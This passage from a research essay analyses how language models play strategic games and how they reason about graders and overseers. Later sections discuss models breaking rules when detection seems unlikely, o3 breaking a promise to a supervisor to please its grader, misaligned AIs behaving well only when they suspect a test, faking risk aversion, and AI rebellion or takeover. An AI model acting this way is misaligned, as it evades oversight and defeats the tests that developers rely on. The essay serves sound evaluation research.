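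*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used a hide-and-seek game with two actions. The seeker wins a point if both players choose the same action, and the hider wins a point if they choose differently. The opponents were programs that learn as they play, and some also model how the other player learns. Xie and colleagues could therefore check a language model's estimates against the opponent's actual "beliefs" and likely actions.

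GPT-5.4, reasoning before it answered, was poor at inferring these beliefs from past rounds. Its estimates of what the opponent expected were typically off by 16 percentage points, while always answering 50% would have been off by only 11. GPT-5.4 was much better at using information about its opponent than at inferring it. In a separate test with 54 decisions, it picked the best action 52 times when the researchers gave it the opponent's correct belief, but only 36 times when it used its own estimate.

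Xie and colleagues also found that better play doesn't require more accurate beliefs. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on good moves against an opponent that models how others learn. As seeker, it went from losing 13.5 points per match to winning 2.3. But a version trained on similar data gave worse estimates of opponents' beliefs than a constant guess. In hide-and-seek, forecasts of 51% and 95% lead to the same move. Similarly, in Game 1, P continues whenever the forecast of *f* is above P's threshold.

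### From belief to choice

A model may correctly predict what its opponent will do and still not act on that prediction. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examines this in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The researchers trained probes, simple statistical tools that estimate facts about a game from a model's internal activity just before it answers. They compared these estimates with the model's answers to direct questions.

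The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five tasks. One task was to estimate how often an opponent with a fixed strategy played each of two moves. If the models had chosen the best reply to the probe's estimate, they would have earned more in about 95% of the games. Llama 3.1 beat random choice by only about a third as much as it could have.

That estimate is close to a simple count of the opponent's past moves, so it requires little inference about the opponent's intentions. In a harder task that comes closer to forward induction, the opponent had one of two possible sets of payoffs, and the model had to infer which set from the opponent's moves. Both the probes and the models' own answers were much less accurate here, sometimes little better than chance. Yet the larger models chose the best reply more often in this task than in the easier ones. Sobotka and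 colleagues suggest that these models were responding directly to the payoffs and past moves, without working out what type of opponent they faced.

The gap between belief and choice also appears without an opponent. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss 20B moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs about its location and the value it placed on each position. They then calculated how much value it lost by not choosing the best move according to those estimates. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

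The size of this gap is uncertain because it depends on the estimated values, which predicted only 45% of the moves the model made after reasoning. Random guessing among the four directions would get 25% right. Still, the result suggests that experiments with reasoning switched off may understate how well a model's choices follow from its beliefs.

### Explanations written by models

The Groningen experiments showed that people's explanations of their choices can fit more than one theory. A model's explanation has the further weakness that it may not describe what led to the choice. Zhang and Sarkar cite earlier studies in which models acted on details of a question that their explanations never mentioned.

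To measure when a decision forms, Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss 20B at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. The preferred move typically settled about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the text clearly stated a choice, the preference had nearly always settled before that statement, typically 523 tokens earlier. So a reason that appears just before the stated choice may come too late to have affected it. The written reasoning can still affect the choice, though. When the researchers pasted in reasoning from a different decision, the model's choice tended to follow it.

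In Zhang and Sarkar's experiment, the models' choices usually matched their stated beliefs when they knew the opponent's depth of reasoning, but there were clear exceptions when they had to infer it. Against the deepest opponents in the new 11–20 game, models identified the opponent's move almost perfectly, but in 64 of 80 cases they chose 70, the move of a player who doesn't think about the opponent at all.

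Models were also more accurate when their reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected them to do. Sonnet 4.6, for example, was right 40% of the time with such a remark and 19% without one. Zhang and Sarkar's figures don't support their further claim that the models that make more of these remarks perform better. Sonnet made them in 6% of cases and was right about 21% of the time overall, while DeepSeek made them in 66% and was right about 18% of the time. The remarks may just be more common in cases that are easier for a model.

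Affonso counted words in what models wrote while playing. Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation through the ninth round, then switched to words about strategy and defection in the tenth. This fits a plan to build trust and then exploit it, but a model about to defect will probably write about defecting whatever its reason.

An explanation is more useful if it leads to a prediction. If a model's explanation for continuing is that C had turned down a large payoff, the model should be less likely to continue when C has turned down a small one. An experimenter can test this by changing the payoff.

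### A two-game test for models

No study described here does this in a centipede game, and none tests the best models of December 2026. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, are weaker. Some results on risk and belief come from much older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The poor results on inferring an opponent's beliefs, in particular, may no longer hold.

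The test proposed here keeps the structure of Games 1 and 2 but changes the numbers:

| Ending | C gets | P gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | 62 in Game 1, 38 in Game 2 | 20 |
| *c* | 17 | 50 |
| *e* | 47 | 20 |
| *g* | 12 | 80 |
| *h* | 93 | 60 |

The model plays P. C gets 47 at *e*, which is still less than C gives up in Game 1 and more than C gives up in Game 2. Under forward induction, P should therefore still continue in Game 1 and stop in Game 2. P again moves first in Game 1′.

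The wording should be new too. For instance, two haulage firms might take turns deciding whether to close a joint contract or extend it. The prompt should specify who runs the other firm, such as a person who can see all the payoffs, because a model may predict different behaviour from a person than from a simple program. Testers should also vary the order and labels of the options, given the biases that Buchanan and Foster found.

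The experimenter then asks these questions, each in a new conversation so that one answer can't influence another:

- What does P get if P extends the contract and C then closes it? This is the kind of question that GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano got wrong.
- How likely is C to extend the contract at the next step, as a percentage?
- Does P close the contract or extend it?
- If P gets the last choice, does P take *g* or *h*?
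- Would P rather have 50 points for certain, or a gamble that pays 80 with a stated probability and 20 otherwise?

The last question is the matching lottery proposed in the previous section. A risk-neutral model would switch to the gamble at 50%. The question about *g* and *h* matters because a model that would choose *h*, as GPT-5.1's play suggests it might, gets only 60 at the end. If it were otherwise selfish and risk-neutral, it would need a 75% chance of *f* before continuing.

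Because every game is the model's first, it can't learn from its results when C will stop, as the Groningen students could.

Suppose a model switches to the gamble at 50% and would choose *g* at the end. Its other answers might then form one of these patterns (the percentages are only examples):

| Forecast of *f* in Games 1, 2 and 1′ | P's choice | What this would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85%, 25%, 40% | continues only in Game 1 | the model interprets C's first move and acts on it |
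| 85%, 25%, 40% | stops in all three | it interprets the move when asked, but doesn't use this when it chooses |
| 40%, 40%, 40% | stops in all three | it weighs the gamble and ignores C's first move |
| 2%, 2%, 2% | stops in all three | it reasons backwards from the end |
| 40%, 40%, 40% | continues only in Game 1 | its forecast doesn't explain its choice, which might reflect gratitude or a remembered answer |

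The first pattern still doesn't show whether the model has inferred that C has a plan or that C likes to gamble. To find out, the experimenter could show the model that C is cautious with lotteries, as in the tests proposed in the previous section, and ask for the forecast again.

To test how a model's own attitude to risk affects its choices, the experimenter needs models with similar forecasts but different switching points. If two models both put the chance of *f* at 60%, one that starts accepting the gamble at 50% should continue, and one that starts at 70% should stop. The experimenter could also compare versions of one model trained to have different attitudes to risk. Buchanan and Foster showed that such training is possible with Llama 3.1 8B. If the switching points don't predict the models' choices, risk attitude as measured here doesn't explain those choices.

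An experimenter would need about 170 answers per game to reliably detect a difference as large as the one the Dutch students showed between Games 1 and 2 (about 60% versus 45%). The answers should come from many different wordings of the prompt, because an odd phrase in a single prompt could affect all 170.

### Remembering the answer

Language models are trained on a lot of game theory, probably including papers on these games. A model could therefore give the right answer because the game resembles one in its training data. Zhang and Sarkar cite two recent studies that suggest this happens. In one, performance dropped sharply when researchers replaced well-known games with games that had randomly generated payoffs. In the other, models kept playing the familiar strategy after researchers changed the payoffs to make another strategy better.

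A model could appear to use backward or forward induction when it is only recalling a familiar answer or argument. The best-known result about centipede games is that backward induction has the first player stop immediately, so a model that recognises the game may stop without working anything out. That might explain why GPT-5.4 Nano played so "rationally" and still failed the comprehension test. A model might also recall that a player who gives up a sure payoff must be aiming for a higher one, and then forecast *f* in Game 1 without checking whether the payoffs support this.

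Raising C's payoff at *e* in Game 1 from 47 to 70 can expose the second kind of recall. C still gives up 62 by playing *b*, but stopping at *e* is now a sensible plan if C is confident that P will continue. A model that uses the payoffs should therefore become much less sure of *f*, while one that relies on the remembered rule should forecast *f* as before. The change tests only whether the model uses the payoffs. It can't separate forward induction from a belief about C's taste for risk, because a higher sure payoff at *e* also makes gambling on *h* less attractive.

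The experimenter could also present the same payoffs once as a "centipede game" and once as the haulage contract. If the model continues more in Game 1 than in Game 2 only when the prompt uses that name, the name is probably triggering a memorized answer.

A model that learned forward induction from a textbook and applies it correctly to new payoffs has still made the inference, just as a person who learned it that way would have. But the model may apply the method only when a problem looks like a textbook exercise, so the results for the haulage contract are a better guide to how it would treat an unexpected move in ordinary work.

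## Testing how a model reasons about developers and overseers

In the haulage test, a model has to predict what another firm will do. A deployed model also has a developer, which trains it, and often an overseer, a person or system that checks its behaviour and can respond to it. The model may follow a rule because it values the rule, because it expects the overseer to notice a violation, or because it is unwilling to risk the overseer noticing. In Game 1, we separated what P wants, what P expects from C and how much risk P accepts, and we can try to separate the model's reasons in the same way.

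### A rule that a model could break

In a constructed example, a model can do a task in a permitted way, which is worth 40 points to it for certain, or in a forbidden way, which is worth 100 points if the overseer doesn't notice and nothing if the overseer does. The model estimates the chance that the overseer will notice as *d*.

A risk-neutral model compares 40 with 100(1 − *d*), so it complies when *d* is above 60%. If the model's utility is the square root of its points, it compares √40 (about 6.3) with 10(1 − *d*) and complies when *d* is above about 37%. A model that values the rule itself more than the extra points complies for any *d*.

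All three models comply if they think the chance of detection is 80%, so an overseer who watches them only under close supervision can't tell them apart. They behave differently when oversight changes:

| Model | 80% chance of detection | 50% | 20% | No rule, but a 50% chance of getting nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-neutral | complies | breaks the rule | breaks the rule | gambles |
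| Square-root utility | complies | complies | breaks the rule | takes the 40 |
| Values the rule, otherwise risk-neutral | complies | complies | complies | gambles |

In the last column, both ways of doing the task are permitted, and the riskier one fails half the time. The cautious model still takes the 40, but the model that cared about the rule now chooses the riskier way, so a tester can tell the two models apart without weakening oversight.

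A model might also value the rule only a little. Suppose a risk-neutral model treats any violation as a loss of 23 points. Like the cautious model, it complies when *d* is above 37%. If the tester multiplies all the task's payoffs by ten, the cautious model's threshold stays at 37%, but the risk-neutral model's rises to about 58% because 23 points are now smaller relative to the payoffs.

### An inspection that the overseer paid for

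So far, we have taken the model's estimate of *d* as given. A model that uses forward induction would base that estimate partly on what the overseer has already done. Here is a second constructed example, in which the overseer is a manager.

The manager can buy a full log of the model's work for 10 points, or do without it. Reading the log takes time worth 30 points to the manager and always reveals any violation. Finding a violation is worth 60 points to the manager. The model learns that the manager has bought the log and chooses between the permitted and the forbidden option. The manager then decides whether to read the log. In another version, the manager gets the same log free, and everything after that is the same.

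Once the manager has the log, reading it is worthwhile if the manager thinks a violation is more than 50% likely. That is true in both versions, so a model that considers only what is still to come should treat them alike. But a manager who buys the log and doesn't read it ends up 10 points worse off than one who never buys it, whatever the model did and whatever the manager's attitude to risk, so a manager who bought the log must have planned to read it. That plan makes sense only if the manager thought a violation was at least two-thirds likely.

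Suppose the model thinks a manager with a free log is as likely to read it as not. It then estimates *d* at 50% for the free log and close to 100% for the paid one. If it is risk-neutral and its options are still worth 40 and 100, it breaks the rule when the log was free and complies when the manager paid. A risk-neutral model that ignores the payment breaks the rule both times. The cautious model and the one that values the rule comply both times, so the tester has to ask them for a forecast.

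The manager must also not expect the model to learn of the purchase. Otherwise, the manager might buy the log only as a deterrent, and the model could not infer from the purchase that the manager plans to read it.

A model could also raise its forecast because people like to use what they have paid for. To check this, the tester could add a version in which the manager's employer deducts the 10 points automatically. A model using forward induction should then make the same forecast as for the free log, because a payment the manager didn't choose is not evidence of a plan. If the model instead expects people to use whatever they have paid for, its forecast should match the one for the log the manager chose to buy. The model might also conclude that this manager is generally strict, and the tester would have to separate that from the manager's plan, just as C's taste for risk has to be separated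 from C's plan.

### Employees and employers

The experiment closest to these examples uses an inspection game and appears in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). In each of 150 rounds, the participant played an employee who chose to work or shirk, while an employer chose at the same time whether to inspect. The employer was a program, fitted to earlier human play, that tracked how often the employee worked and took into account what the employee expected. The 67 human participants thought they were playing a person.

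The published formulas and average payoffs imply that an employee won 50 points by working when the employer inspected or by shirking when the employer didn't, and otherwise got nothing. Because there were only two possible results, as with payment in lottery tickets, the game can measure what a player expects an overseer to do but not the player's attitude to risk.

Sohail and colleagues also ran some models with an extra instruction to predict the employer's move before choosing:

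| Player | Average payoff per round | Rounds spent working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | about 27 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 27.8 | 47% |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 1% |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 25.1 | 40% |

GPT-5 did about as well as people. Both made the winning choice only 53–55% of the time, slightly better than tossing a coin, which would have earned 25 points on average. GPT-5 clearly outscored people at rock-paper-scissors against other programs, so its small margin here may be partly due to how unpredictable this employer was.

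Without the instruction to predict first, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked nearly every time, even though the employer inspected in almost two thirds of rounds. Predicting first helped GPT-4.1, whose predictions were better than chance. It also helped DeepSeek, whose predictions were no better than chance, but apparently only because DeepSeek stopped shirking every time.

Sohail and colleagues also fitted several models of learning to the choices. In the model that best fitted both people and GPT-5, the employee considers how its own choices affect what the employer expects. However, when the researchers used this model to simulate GPT-5's play, the simulated player switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, while the real GPT-5 switched in 53%. The language models also had a written record of the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them.

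The employer never gave up anything before the employee chose, so the experiment can't test forward induction. A tester could test it by letting the employer buy the right to inspect in some rounds and get it free in others.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

For much of a model's training, its overseer is a grader, an automated process that scores its answers. The model may learn to do what its developer wants, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both usually lead to the same behaviour, because developers try to build graders that reward the behaviour developers want.

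*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

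They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that valued the promise itself would have kept it under both beliefs about the grader. The late version usually kept it only when it thought the grader rewarded honesty. The early version was less sensitive to the grader, but it still broke the promise in about a quarter of cases or more. The released o3 also had safety training, so we can't infer its behavior from these figures.

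The documents had to give the grader and the leadership opposite wishes. In preliminary tests, the documents described only one authority at a time, and models assumed the others agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership wanted it too, and adopted it. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. If documents described only the grader's wishes, a model acting to please its developer could change its behaviour just as much as one acting to get a high score.

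To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version had been trained to please. When they applied it to harmless choices of coding style in o3, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, but preferences between the other authorities changed little.

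The models' written reasoning gave a less complete picture. In other tests of reward-seeking, the o3 versions reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%, so they must sometimes have acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it.

This is good evidence that a model's beliefs about its overseer can cause it to follow or break a rule. It isn't evidence about risk attitudes, because the documents changed what the grader rewards, not how likely the grader is to notice a broken rule. A tester could extend the method with documents in which graders check 20%, 50% or 80% of a model's work. If the payoffs were 40 and 100, a risk-neutral model that believed the documents would comply only at 80%, while the cautious model would also comply at 50%.

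### When the task might be a test

A model may also comply because it thinks that the situation is a test. Suppose that in the example with 40 and 100 points, testers always notice a violation, while an overseer in real use notices 20% of them. If the model thinks it is in a test with probability *t*, its overall chance of detection is

*t* + 0.2(1 − *t*).

A risk-neutral model then complies when *t* is above 50%, and one with square-root utility complies when *t* is above about 21%. Both would break the rule if they were sure the task was real. A tester who sees them comply could easily conclude that they value the rule.

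Some models recognise such tests. In examples from Højmark and colleagues, a model treats a conflict between the grader and another authority as a trap and chooses the answer it thinks the testers want. GPT-5.5 did this when the conflict was between the grader and the user. This is one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's wishes in the prompt.

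An AI's suspicion that it is being tested can also be useful. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses a developer who doesn't know whether an AI is aligned, meaning that it shares the developer's goals, and who runs some tests before deciding whether to deploy it. If the AI can recognise a test, a misaligned AI behaves well until deployment and badly afterwards, so the tests can't distinguish it from an aligned one. The paper therefore assumes that the tests look exactly like the real task and that the AI doesn't remember earlier tests. The assumption about memory is less strange for an AI than for a person, since a developer can run many copies of a model that have no information about each other.

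We can work through a case with their payoffs. A misaligned AI gets 3 for behaving badly in the real task, −1 for behaving well in it and 0 if the developer doesn't deploy it. The developer deploys it only if it behaves well in all *n* tests. Because the AI can't tell one occasion from another, it has to behave well with the same probability *g* every time. On average, it gets

*g*ⁿ(3 − 4*g*),

which is highest when *g* = 3*n* / (4(*n* + 1)). The results are:

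| Number of tests | Chance that the misaligned AI behaves well each time | Chance that it passes every test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 5 | 63% | 10% |
| 10 | 68% | 2% |

Running more tests screens out most misaligned AIs, because an AI that never misbehaved when it might be in a test would never misbehave in the real task either. It also disciplines the misaligned AIs that pass, making them behave well more often once deployed. Chen and colleagues prove that with enough tests the developer can screen almost perfectly, even if the AI gets imperfect clues about which tasks are real. But to get the most discipline from tests, the developer has to commit in advance to a rule for which AIs to deploy.

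The same uncertainty, however, makes a model's behaviour harder to explain. With ten tests, this misaligned AI behaves well about two thirds of the time without valuing good behaviour at all. The tester has to measure *t* as well as *d*, but asking a model whether it thinks it is in a test may make it more suspicious.

### Training models to avoid risk

Some researchers want to give models a particular attitude to risk. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) consider the possibility that an AI will have goals its developer didn't intend. They suggest paying AIs for their work and letting them spend the money on their own goals, within limits, so that a misaligned AI would have something to lose by rebelling.

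The payment has to be enormous if the AI is risk-neutral. An AI that sees a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe to cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. In their main example, an AI with *w* dollars has a utility of

1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*).

This AI prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Economists call its attitude constant absolute risk aversion, because its choices between gambles don't depend on how much money it already has. Its utility can never exceed 1, however large the prize.

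We can see the effect by returning to the constructed example, counting points as dollars. The permitted option still pays 40, but the forbidden one now pays different amounts. The table shows how likely detection must be before each model complies:

| Forbidden payoff | Risk-neutral | Square-root utility | Thornley and MacAskill's example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 60% | 37% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 80% | 67% |
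| 1,000,000 | 99.996% | 99.4% | 67% |

Ordinary caution doesn't help much when the prize is huge, but with Thornley and MacAskill's utility function, a 67% chance of detection is enough however large the prize is.

A small payment can therefore outweigh a chance of taking over the world. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that $394, or about ten cents a day, is enough to get the AI to cooperate if it sees a 50% chance that rebellion would succeed and a 51% chance that people would pay it as promised. More risk aversion isn't always better, because an extremely risk-averse AI would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of working for a 51% chance of $394.

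The AI must think payment is more likely than successful rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI powerful enough to be nearly certain its rebellion would succeed won't think this. They hope people could first pay less powerful AIs to reveal their goals and help with safety research.

They also suggest ways to make the offers believable, such as a record of past payments or a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests. An AI might treat a developer's spending on a trust as evidence of a plan to pay, just as the model did with the manager's purchase of the log. But that inference works only if a developer who didn't plan to pay would have no reason to spend the money. A developer who stood to gain more from the AI's work than the trust cost might set up the trust and still try to avoid paying. The AI should therefore give more weight to whether the trust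 is binding than to what it cost.

### Does caution learned on small gambles last?

Developers can't let an AI practise on real chances to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope it stays cautious when the stakes are much higher. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution carries over in this way in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B in several ways on low-stakes choices, then asked it about prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger.

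According to the workshop abstract, the share of safe choices at the highest stakes rose from 2.45% to about 65% after fine-tuning on worked answers. The July version of the paper gives these figures as 2% and about 70%. Training on pairs of better and worse answers brought the share to 52%. Smaller and larger Qwen models and models from two other families gave similar results.

This is a large change from training on small gambles, but Zhang and colleagues say it isn't consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. If each choice were independent, a model that chose safely 70% of the time would make three safe choices in a row only about a third of the time.

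The questions also had little to do with oversight. In one example, a model has $70,000 and chooses between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If either gamble fails, the model loses the $70,000. The researchers call the first option "cooperate" and the second "rebel", but the question includes no rule, overseer or rebellion. The results therefore show how models respond to gambles with stated odds, but not whether a model would follow a rule when it had to make its own estimate of the odds of detection.

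In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a broader kind of training on newer models. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained models to behave as if they had been given such a description. The training used open-ended situations, without the lists of numerical options that appeared in the test.

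The researchers then changed the form of the questions, for instance by putting the decision inside a larger task or having the model act through a software tool. The best character-trained versions of two Qwen models chose as intended 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46–57% for versions trained on the original type of question. With two Gemma models, however, the older methods did as well or better. One of the character-trained Gemma models was also too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

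As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. That could make promises of later payment less attractive to them, although Dhoot and colleagues didn't test this. Ordinary training affects risk attitudes too. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes them more risk-averse.

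### Objections to risk-averse AIs

Critics object that caution may only postpone a rebellion. A risk-averse AI could accept payments until it was almost sure of winning, while a risk-neutral one might rebel too early and fail. A failed rebellion would be dramatic evidence of danger, and people might take it more seriously than an AI that revealed its goals for money in a laboratory. Defenders reply that relying on a failed rebellion as a warning means risking a successful one. They add that people could dismiss a failed attempt as a malfunction, and that a cautious AI could do a lot of useful safety work in the meantime.

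Caution could also stop an AI from accepting a deal. If the AI suspects the offer is a trap, admitting to bad goals is a gamble. Making the AI more risk-averse doesn't help if it thinks honesty is the risky option. The developer has to change what the AI believes about the offer.

A more serious problem is that an AI could fake risk aversion. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that an ambitious AI that understood its training could choose the cautious answers because its trainers reward them, then rebel later. They think faking is less likely here than with other training goals, because risk aversion is simple, easy to reward accurately and compatible with many different final goals. An AI that wants paperclips can still be risk-averse about resources, whereas training an AI to follow instructions means giving it one particular goal.

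The experiments on generalisation can't settle whether an AI is faking risk aversion. They show that a habit learned on small gambles partly carries over to large ones, but an AI that was faking would also choose cautiously on hypothetical questions about large gambles. Højmark and colleagues' result for the late version of o3 gives some reason to worry, since that model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. If an AI's risk aversion depended on the same thing, it might disappear when the AI thought nobody was grading it.

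### How far the comparison with Game 1 holds

In Game 1, both players can see how many marbles they would get at each ending. Nobody tells a model at work what it would gain by breaking a rule, and the developer may not know either. But the model's threshold for complying depends on its payoffs. If the forbidden option were worth only 60 points to a risk-neutral model, it would comply whenever detection was more than 33% likely. It would then look more cautious than the model with square-root utility, whose threshold was 37% when the prize was 100.

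A developer who notices a violation can also try to change what the model wants by retraining it, whereas C can only affect how many marbles P gets. A model might therefore comply to protect its goals from change, which is hard to express as a payoff of 0. It might also comply without estimating anything, because earlier training removed its tendency to break the rule. Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal.

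Finally, a model may doubt that its task is real, whereas P knows that Game 1 is real. This doubt affects the model's behaviour in the same direction as a fear of detection.

A tester can vary a model's beliefs and its payoffs separately, which is much harder to do with people. The tester can train one copy of the model on documents in which graders check little of its work and another copy on documents in which they check a lot, then change only the payoffs in the prompt.

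The tester can also make some comparisons without knowing the payoffs. One is to find the chance of detection at which a model starts to comply, then remove the rule and find the chance of ordinary failure at which it starts to choose the safe option. If only the gamble affects the model's choices, the two thresholds should be the same, whatever the payoffs are. If the model starts to comply at a 37% chance of detection but accepts up to a 60% chance of ordinary failure, something about the rule or the overseer affects its choices beyond the chance of getting nothing.

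A tester can check for forward induction in a similar way by comparing the paid and free logs. The tester needs to state only the manager's costs and benefits, not the model's, and can ask the model how likely the manager is to read the log. If the forecast is higher only when the manager chose to pay, the model is inferring something from that choice, whatever its own attitude to risk.

These comparisons still require the model to believe what the tester tells it. A model that suspects a test might forecast in every version that the manager will read the log, because it expects the testers to read everything. The tester would then see the same forecast for each log, even if the model could draw the inference about a real manager.
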